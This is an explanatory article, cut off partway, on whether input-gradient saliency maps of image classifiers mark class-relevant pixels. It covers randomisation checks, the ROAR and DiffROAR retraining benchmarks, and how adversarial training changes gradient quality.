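# Do input gradients of image classifiers highlight discriminative features, and what does adversarial robustness change?

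## Input gradients, saliency maps and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or lorry. Finding out which parts of an image led to the classifier's answer is much harder than measuring how often it is right. It matters in practice because a classifier that reaches the right diagnosis from the hospital's stamp in the corner of a scan will fail at the next hospital. A common approach is to compute how steeply the classifier's output changes with each pixel, and to treat the pixels with the steepest slopes as the important ones. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the assumption that these pixels are the important ones, and found that it can fail badly for networks trained in the ordinary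 way but holds reasonably well for networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the image.

### Scores, loss and the input gradient

Write $x$ for the list of an image's pixel values. For each class $c$ the network computes a number $S_c(x)$, the class score or logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

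$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp S_j(x)}$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to make a loss small, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\log P_y(x)$, where $P_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of these outputs (a logit or the loss) with respect to each pixel value. Training instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights, which stay fixed here. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole vector.

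Take an image of three pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.8, 0.2)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and two classes with linear scores:

$$S_{cat} = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 3x_3 + 1$$
$$S_{dog} = -x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3 + 0.7$$

The logits are 1.8 and 0.8, so the prediction is "cat", with a softmax probability of 0.73. If the image does show a cat, the loss is 0.31. The input gradient of the cat logit is $(2, 0.5, -3)$, so lightening the third pixel by 0.1 lowers the cat score by 0.3. By absolute value, the third pixel ranks highest, followed by the first and then the second. The gradient of the loss is about $(-0.81, 0, 1.08)$. The second pixel's entry is exactly zero because that pixel raises both scores equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The choice of which output to differentiate can therefore matter. Shah and colleagues use the logit of the predicted class, and report that their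 results also hold for gradients of the loss.

### How the gradient became an explanation

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single data point. The entries with the largest absolute values mark the inputs that most influence the decision, and their signs give the direction of that influence. In one test of the method, they trained a classifier to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a chemical compound causes mutations, then ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to be harmful ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to counteract the harm had a mean rank of 138.

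Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks and photographs. They started from a linear score like the one above, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, but near a given image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, $S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b$, whose weights $w$ are the input gradient at $x_0$. They took the absolute value of each entry of $w$, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image, called a saliency map.

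They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, starting from the high-gradient pixels and filling in the rest of the object by colour. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winning entry, which unlike theirs was trained on marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. So large gradients do tend to fall somewhere on the object.

The Taylor step is still the weak point because it describes tiny changes around $x_0$, whereas someone who asks which pixels mattered often wants to know how much each pixel contributed to the score. The two measures differ even in the linear example, where the third pixel has the largest slope, but weight times pixel value is 1.0 for the first pixel and only −0.6 for the third.

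SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are two well-known refinements of the raw gradient. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the input gradients of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added, because the raw gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline (usually a black image) to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. It is meant for functions that flatten out. The paper gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 credits the input with the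 full change in output, which is 1.

These are all attribution methods, which score or rank the pixels of one image by their supposed importance to the prediction. They are still widely used. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) write in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are especially popular because they are simple and require little computation.

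Ranking coordinates (entries in the pixel list) by input gradient magnitude relies on what Shah and colleagues call assumption (A), that coordinates with larger input gradient magnitude are more relevant to the model's prediction than those with smaller magnitude. They argue that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need a suitably modified version of the same assumption.

### Sensitivity, class information and appearance

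Assumption (A) concerns relevance to the model's prediction. In their abstract Shah and colleagues phrase it differently, as the claim that gradients "noisily highlight discriminative task-relevant features", and a discriminative feature is a part of the input that carries information about the correct class. People who call a pixel important may mean either of these, or something else again, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

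- How sensitive is the output to this pixel? The input gradient measures this by definition, for very small changes.
- Does the pixel carry class information? This depends on the data. A pixel can be informative whether or not any given model uses it.
- Does the map look sensible to a person?

Sensitivity and class information come apart easily. Baehrens and colleagues describe points in a plane that form three clusters side by side, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. Only the horizontal coordinate separates the classes. At the centre of the middle cluster, however, the class probability is at its peak, so its slope is zero in every direction, and the one informative coordinate gets a score of zero. (They suggest looking at second derivatives in such cases, which do pick out the horizontal direction.)

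A model can also leave an informative feature unused. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class problem in which the first feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and each of many other features is only weakly related to it. For example, there might be 10,000 weak features, each shifted towards the correct class by 0.04 against random noise with standard deviation 1. Any one of them gives the right label about 52% of the time, but their average is right more than 99.9% of the time because averaging cancels most of the noise. A classifier that uses only this average is nearly perfect, and its gradient with respect to the first feature is exactly zero, even though that feature is by far the most informative single input.

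The input gradient can also be sizeable at pixels that carry no class information. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels may be black, with value 0, in every image. The weights attached to them in a linear classifier then never affect the loss during training, so they stay at their random starting values unless regularization shrinks them. The input gradient at the corners depends on these random weights.

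A cleaner-looking gradient map is not necessarily more faithful to the model. Raw gradient maps of ordinary networks look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background, and Smilkov and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance whether the specks are a fault of the method or an accurate record of how the network classifies. Shah and colleagues point to earlier tests in which several methods with better-looking maps, including Integrated Gradients, produced much the same map after the model was randomised, while the plain gradient changed as it should. A map that barely changes when the model is randomised can contain little information about that model. Bhusal and colleagues therefore use separate measures, a 65-person study of how people judge the maps and a pixel-removal score for how faithful the maps are to the model.

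### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The input gradient can also be used to attack the classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, can make the network misclassify it. The changed image is called an adversarial example. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different images.

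Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this to many small changes adding up. If a linear score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in its most harmful direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. No input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. With an average weight of only 0.02, changing each value by 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves the score by about 1.9, enough to overturn the one-point lead of "cat" over "dog" in the example above. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same explanation to deep networks because they thought these behave almost linearly near an image, though *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the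 path to an adversarial image crosses many linear pieces of the network. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, works whether or not that explanation holds. It adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the loss's input gradient to the image, and on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. In the three-pixel example, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15 allows darkening the first pixel and lightening the third by 0.15 each, which cuts the cat's lead by 1.05 and flips the answer to "dog". An $\ell_2$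 budget of 0.15 can cut the lead by at most 0.75, so the answer remains "cat".

A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore means little without its norm. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs, Tsipras and colleagues used 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.314 in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_2$ bound allows a change of 0.314 to one value, or of roughly 0.006 to all 3,072 values at once.

### Adversarial training

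A standard model is one trained on the original images only. A robust model is one trained to keep its prediction under any change within the budget, and the usual way to get one is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form now in general use, a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

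Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $\delta$ for the change to the image, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. The inner maximum looks for the worst permitted change to each image. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep the loss low even so. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which in the $\ell_\infty$ case runs as follows:

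1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the shifted image, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
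5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. The $\ell_2$ version steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shortens the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels with a limit of 8. Seven steps could move a value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit.

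Substitutes that take less compute worked poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random noise of the same size, but fast gradient sign attacks still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out instead of adding up as those of chosen changes do. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step attacks with a large perturbation budget overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

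PGD training works much better but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack and 87.3% of unaltered images, against 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Bhusal and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their 2026 experiments, where adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5%. PGD training also gives no proof of robustness to other kinds of attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is good evidence, though only experimental, that gradient-based attacks won't do much better.

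Adversarial training matters for saliency maps mainly because it acts directly on the input gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a two-class linear model, the worst $\ell_\infty$ change lowers the correct class's lead by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Those weights are the input gradient, so training against the attack discourages gradient spread over many pixels that each help only a little. In the problem with one 95% feature and 10,000 faint ones, an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.08 can reverse every faint feature, which lowers the accuracy of the faint features' average to below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this problem gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, the same as the first feature achieves alone. Training has moved the large gradient to that feature, which is the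 most informative input.

There is no such guarantee for real images. But when Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of robust networks, they saw edges and outlines of the object, while the gradients of standard networks looked like noise. This raised the question of whether large gradients in robust models mark the pixels that distinguish the class.

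## ROAR: deleting the top-ranked pixels and retraining

By 2019 the plain input gradient had done well in one test of attribution methods and badly in another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation tests mentioned in the previous section, in which the gradient's maps changed with the model, as they should. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found that deleting the pixels with the highest gradients and retraining lowered accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random. Both findings can be true, because a map can depend closely on the model and still rank the pixels badly. But together they left it unclear what a large gradient showed about a pixel.

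### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a model has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned remained. They also randomised single layers on their own. The largest network they randomised was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, which they did in 17 stages. Second, they shuffled the labels of two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes), and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images.

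They then compared the maps before and after, for example by computing the rank correlation between the two pixel orderings. Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop runs the same backward pass as the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that keeps positive inputs and replaces all others with zero. Its maps are crisp, and they stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random.

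Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of Integrated Gradients scores almost immediately, but their absolute values still traced the outline of a bird after several more stages of randomization. This is probably because the method's last step multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background pixels of an MNIST image score zero whatever the model does, so the digit stays visible even when the gradient is noise.

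The plain gradient isn't free of such effects. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient of a very small untrained network, which slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

Here $a$ is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image, all the $a$ values are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of $a$ values changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows edges even though the filter is random and untrained. This is a reason for caution about the outlines that Tsipras and colleagues saw in the gradients of robust networks, because a person can't tell by looking how much of an outline comes from training.

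Passing the randomisation checks shows only that a map depends on the weights and the labels. A method could pass them but rank the pixels in a useless order. Researchers still use the checks for this limited purpose. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the layer-by-layer version for a new type of image classifier.

### Why deletion needs retraining

A more direct test of a ranking is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Researchers had done this for some years without retraining the classifier. But accuracy may then fall either because the deleted pixels carried information about the class or because the altered images are unlike any in the training set.

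Hooker and colleagues measured how much the second cause matters by deleting pixels at random. Their network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant. A new network, trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information, but the first network couldn't use it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so a random tenth of them gives a rough picture of the whole.

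They also built a case in which the right ranking is known. Each data point has 16 features, only four of which depend on the class:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, and $a$ is zero outside the first four features. The random number $z$ decides the class, $\eta$ is noise shared by all 16 features, and $\epsilon$ is a small amount of separate noise in each. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, so a linear classifier has to subtract it, and the twelve uninformative features help with that. Blanking those twelve makes the subtraction less accurate, even though the four informative features are unchanged.

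Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the twelve uninformative features above the four informative ones. When they deleted features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had deleted all twelve uninformative features, 75% of the total.

### The procedure

The name ROAR stands for "remove and retrain". For one attribution method, Hooker and colleagues proceeded as follows:

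1. Train a network on the original images. They used ResNet-50, a common architecture for photographs.
2. Compute the method's ranking of the pixels for every image in the training set and the test set.
3. Replace the top-ranked fraction $t$ of each image's pixels with the average value of their colour channel. They used $t$ = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
4. Train a new ResNet-50 from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
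5. Repeat step 4 five times and average the accuracies.

The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking. In the notation of Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, step 3 turns an image $x$ into $(1-M)\odot x$, where the mask $M$ is 1 at the pixels to erase and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (They erase to zero, which is the average value if the images have been centred first.)

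The datasets were ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images), Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 photographs of dishes). A random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a standard edge detector, served as controls that involve no model. An attribution method that doesn't beat these controls gives no evidence about where the information lies.

ROAR takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and produced 540 altered datasets, including those for a companion test that kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight methods and used the small CIFAR-10 images because ImageNet would have taken too much computing.

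A drop in accuracy is fairly good evidence that the deleted pixels were informative. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have carried the same information. If several features are exact copies, accuracy won't fall until the last copy is deleted. Hooker and colleagues used several deletion fractions partly for this reason, since a sudden fall late in the curve would reveal the copies. The retrained network could also rely on pixels that the original network ignored when it produced the ranking, so ROAR measures the class information in the pixels more directly than it measures what the original model used.

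### Plain gradients against a random ranking

These are the test accuracies, in per cent, after Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels and retrained:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
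| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Plain gradients did worse than the random ranking at all five fractions. With half the pixels deleted on ImageNet, for example, accuracy was 70.97% for gradients and 69.13% for random deletion. Integrated Gradients did worse still. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar ROAR result for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were deleted.

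But these rankings used the signed gradient, so pixels with large negative gradients were ranked as least important. In the previous section's three-pixel example, where the gradient of the cat score is (2, 0.5, −3), the third pixel would rank last although the score is most sensitive to it. Assumption (A) is about magnitude. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, plain gradients did slightly better than random. Shah and colleagues cite the benchmark as suggesting that input gradients are no better than a random ranking, which fits the results for signed gradients but not for squared ones.

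SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Both start from 15 noisy copies of the image, as ordinary SmoothGrad does. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each copy's gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across copies. The table shows both methods applied to plain gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, was among the worst methods. Networks retrained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy on Birdsnap and 83.14% on Food 101, within two points of their accuracy on intact images.

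Squaring alone helped a little and averaging alone did harm, so neither accounts for the gain from combining them. Hooker and colleagues left the reason open, but they noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. This may explain much of the difference, because a network can fill in scattered holes from neighbouring pixels. It also raises a doubt about the test itself, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argues that ROAR is biased towards blurred maps.

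### Adversarially trained networks under ROAR

Hooker and colleagues compared attribution methods on a fixed model. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) instead kept the attribution method fixed and varied how they trained the model, to test whether the clearer gradients of robust networks also located the important pixels better. They cited Guided Backprop as a warning against judging by eye.

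They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 40-step projected gradient descent, the attack described in the previous section. For the $\ell_2$ norm, they raised the perturbation budget from 0 (standard training) to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so 1.6 corresponds to 0.8 on the more usual scale from 0 to 1. They trained another series with $\ell_\infty$ budgets in steps of 0.002. For each network, they ranked the pixels by the gradient of the loss, deleted the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and averaged the accuracy of three retrained networks.

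To get one number per model, they plotted accuracy against the fraction deleted and took the area above the curve, which is large when accuracy falls early. From this they subtracted the same area for a random ranking:

$$\mu_{\text{ROAR}} = \text{area above the curve for the gradient} - \text{area above the curve for a random ranking}$$

A positive score means the gradient's ranking beats a random one. There is a matching score for the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the lowest-ranked ones. It uses the area under the accuracy curve, because a good ranking keeps accuracy high in that test.

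The ROAR score rose with the budget used in training, and Kim and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. The trend held for both norms, and also when they multiplied each gradient by its pixel value, which gave higher scores than the gradient alone. Their explanation is that ROAR blanks a pixel completely, so a measure of the pixel's whole contribution should do better than a measure of its slope. The one exception to the trend was the plain loss gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks in the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels.

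But the scores fell almost steadily as accuracy on unaltered images rose. The gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks were smooth and did better in ROAR, while those of $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were sparse and broken up and did better when the top-ranked pixels were kept instead of deleted.

This result was the first good sign that adversarial training changes how informative the gradient ranking is, as well as how the gradients look. It comes from one dataset and one small architecture, whose standard version reached only 73.6% accuracy. Shah and colleagues later tested more datasets and architectures and reported a much larger gap between standard and robust models.

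### The tilting conjecture

Kim and colleagues also proposed that the improvement occurs because adversarial training confines the gradient to directions that stay close to the image manifold. The image manifold is the tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values that look like real images.

They first tested whether this happens. For MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained a generative network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Because the network was trained only on real images, it tends to rebuild a strange image as a more realistic one, so the distance between an image and its rebuilt version measures how far the image lies from the manifold. They then attacked standard and robust networks with large $\ell_2$ changes and measured this distance for the resulting adversarial images. On all three datasets, the images for robust networks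 lay closer to the manifold, and training against larger perturbations brought them closer.

To explain this, they used an idea from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Suppose every data point has a first coordinate close to −1 or 1, depending on its class, and a second coordinate within 0.01 of zero that is unrelated to the class. The classifier $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ gets every point right, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size. But its boundary $f(x) = 0$ passes about 0.1 from the point (1, 0), and its gradient is (1, 10), so ranking by gradient would put the uninformative coordinate first. The boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, and training on the original data doesn't penalise that tilt. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 does, because the attack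 can push points across the tilted boundary. The classifier $f(x) = x_1$, whose boundary is upright, withstands this attack, and its gradient is (1, 0).

Kim and colleagues showed the same effect experimentally in two dimensions. They trained three small networks to separate two elongated clouds of points. One network was trained in the standard way and the other two adversarially, with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. The standard network's boundary was tilted. Adversarial training removed the tilt, more fully at the larger budget, and adversarial changes then moved points towards the other class's cloud.

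Shah and colleagues object that this illustration may mislead. They take it as showing that a robust model's gradient lines up better with the line joining the centres of the two classes, and they quote the caveat in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that "this exact statement is not true beyond two dimensions". For linear classifiers, that paper proves the weaker claim that the largest possible angle between the gradient and that line can be smaller after robust training, so the angle can still grow in individual cases. Shah and colleagues add that other work supports different explanations of why adversarial examples exist.

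The objection means that the two-dimensional picture can't be used as evidence about images with thousands of pixel values. It doesn't affect the distances that Kim and colleagues measured on real datasets, but these show only that adversarial images for robust networks look more realistic. Tilting is one of several possible causes. Shah and colleagues still regard their own experiments on constructed images as support for the wider idea that adversarial training keeps a model's boundary aligned with the data.

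### The bottom of the ranking

ROAR compares deleting the top-ranked pixels with deleting random ones. Assumption (A) instead compares pixels with large gradients to pixels with small ones in the same image. Shah and colleagues point out that a score for the top of the ranking alone can't settle whether (A) holds. If deleting the top 30% of pixels barely lowers accuracy, deleting the bottom 30% may lower it just as little or much more, and the ranking has the order wrong only if the drop is much larger.

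The accuracies that Hooker and colleagues published allow an approximate comparison of the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels, because a companion test kept the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them. On ImageNet, networks trained on only the top tenth of pixels by plain gradient reached 67.63%. Deleting the top 90% leaves the bottom tenth, and networks trained on that reached 66.75%. The corresponding accuracies were 57.51% and 56.08% on Birdsnap, and 78.82% and 78.36% on Food 101. The top and bottom tenths were therefore about equally useful, and both were clearly more useful than a random tenth.

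The ranking was signed, however, so the bottom tenth consists of the pixels with the most negative gradients, which can be as large in magnitude as those at the top. The smallest gradients are in the middle of the ranking. Large gradients of either sign may therefore mark informative pixels, which would agree with assumption (A) and help explain why gradients did worse than random when 90% of the pixels were removed. The retrained networks may also have inferred the class partly from the pattern of blanked pixels. Testing the assumption itself requires ranking the pixels by magnitude and retraining once on the top-ranked pixels and once on the bottom-ranked ones, as Shah and colleagues did with DiffROAR.

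## DiffROAR: comparing top-ranked with bottom-ranked pixels on four image benchmarks

To compute DiffROAR, Shah and colleagues retrain one network on only the pixels with the largest input gradients and another on the same number of pixels with the smallest, then subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. If assumption (A) is right and pixels with larger gradients matter more, DiffROAR should be positive.

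### Unmasking, predictive power and the score

An attribution method $\mathcal{A}$ puts the $d$ values of an image in order, here from the largest absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit to the smallest. To test the order, Shah and colleagues keep a set $S$ of the values and replace the others with zero:

$$x^S_j = \begin{cases} x_j & \text{if } j \in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

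They call this unmasking, and the share of values kept is the unmasking fraction $k$. The set $\mathcal{A}^{top}_k(x)$ holds the first fraction $k$ of the ordered values, and $\mathcal{A}^{bot}_k(x)$ holds the last fraction $k$. Both sets change from image to image because the gradient does. In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of a pixel count separately, so a mask can keep the red value and blank the other two.

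The predictive power of a masking rule $A$ is the best accuracy that any network with a given architecture $M$ could reach on images masked by that rule:

$$\text{PredPower}_M(A) = \sup_{f \in M} \; \Pr\big[f(x^{A(x)}) = y\big]$$

Nobody can search through every possible network, so they estimate this number as ROAR does, from the test accuracy of a new network with architecture $M$ trained on masked images. The estimate will be too low if the training goes badly. The score is then

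$$\text{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A}, k) = \text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}^{top}_k) - \text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}^{bot}_k)$$

The tilted classifier from the previous section, $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$, gives a case small enough to work by hand. Only the first coordinate depends on the class, but the gradient is (1, 10). With $k$ = 50%, each mask keeps one of the two coordinates. The top-ranked one is $x_2$, from which no classifier can do better than 50% if the classes are equally common. The bottom-ranked one is $x_1$, which gives the class every time. The score is

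$$0.50 - 1.00 = -0.50$$

After adversarial training, the classifier is $f(x) = x_1$, with gradient (1, 0). This reverses the order of the two coordinates, and the score becomes +0.50. Both classifiers get every point right, so a negative score doesn't mean the classifier is inaccurate.

### Positive, zero and negative scores

A positive score means that the top-ranked pixels carry more class information than the bottom-ranked ones, as assumption (A) requires. A negative score means that the bottom-ranked pixels, which have the smallest gradients, carry more class information at that $k$.

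A random ranking has an expected score of zero, because its top and bottom sets are equally good on average. A good ranking can also score zero if the pixels are redundant. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every value is negative in one class and positive in the other. Any single pixel then identifies the class, so every ranking scores zero. Photographs are partly redundant too. Hooker and colleagues' networks still recognised most ImageNet images from a random tenth of the pixels, so even a good ranking may have a modest score.

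The size of the score also depends on $k$. Above 50%, the two sets of pixels overlap. At 80%, they share 60% of the image, which is three quarters of what each network receives. At 100%, both networks receive the whole image, so the score must be zero. Small values of $k$ therefore separate good rankings from bad ones best, although they also leave the strangest-looking images.

### Datasets, networks and training

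Shah and colleagues used four datasets, each with ten classes. SVHN contains colour photographs of house-number digits. Fashion MNIST (images of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) are the same datasets as in the earlier sections. ImageNet-10 has 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, and takes less computing than the full 1,000-class version.

The models for SVHN and Fashion MNIST were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so the architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The MLPs had two hidden layers, each twice as wide as the input, or 6,144 units per layer for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 were ResNet50 and ResNet18, convolutional networks with 50 and 18 layers that slide small filters over the image.

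The plots that Shah and colleagues published include these adversarially trained models, alongside a standard model for each dataset:

| Dataset | Network | $\ell_2$ budgets | $\ell_\infty$ budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two-hidden-layer MLP | 0.10, 0.25 | 1/255, 2/255 |
| Fashion MNIST | Two-hidden-layer MLP | 0.5, 1 | 4/255, 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.25, 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | 1 | 2/255, 4/255 |

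All the models trained for at most 500 passes through the data, stopping early if the training loss fell below 0.001. For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues used projected gradient descent with eight steps of size $\varepsilon/4$, starting at the original image rather than at a random point near it. They then tested the models with 16-step attacks. As usual, the robust models withstood these attacks much better than the standard ones but were less accurate on unaltered images.

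For each model they computed the score at $k$ = 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and averaged it over five runs. Eleven fractions, two masks and five runs require up to 110 retrained networks for one curve. They compared the curves with two baselines, a random ranking and the gradient of a linear model. For a given class, the linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so it can't adapt to where the object is.

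### Standard models: a pass, a tie and two failures

The standard MLP on SVHN had a positive DiffROAR score at every $k$ below 100%, so pixels with larger gradients carried more information about the digit.

On Fashion MNIST, the same kind of network did no better than the random and linear baselines at most values of $k$. Its top and bottom masks were about equally poor at hiding the informative parts of the image. The two MLP results show that whether a standard model's input gradients highlight discriminative features depends on the data as well as on the type of network.

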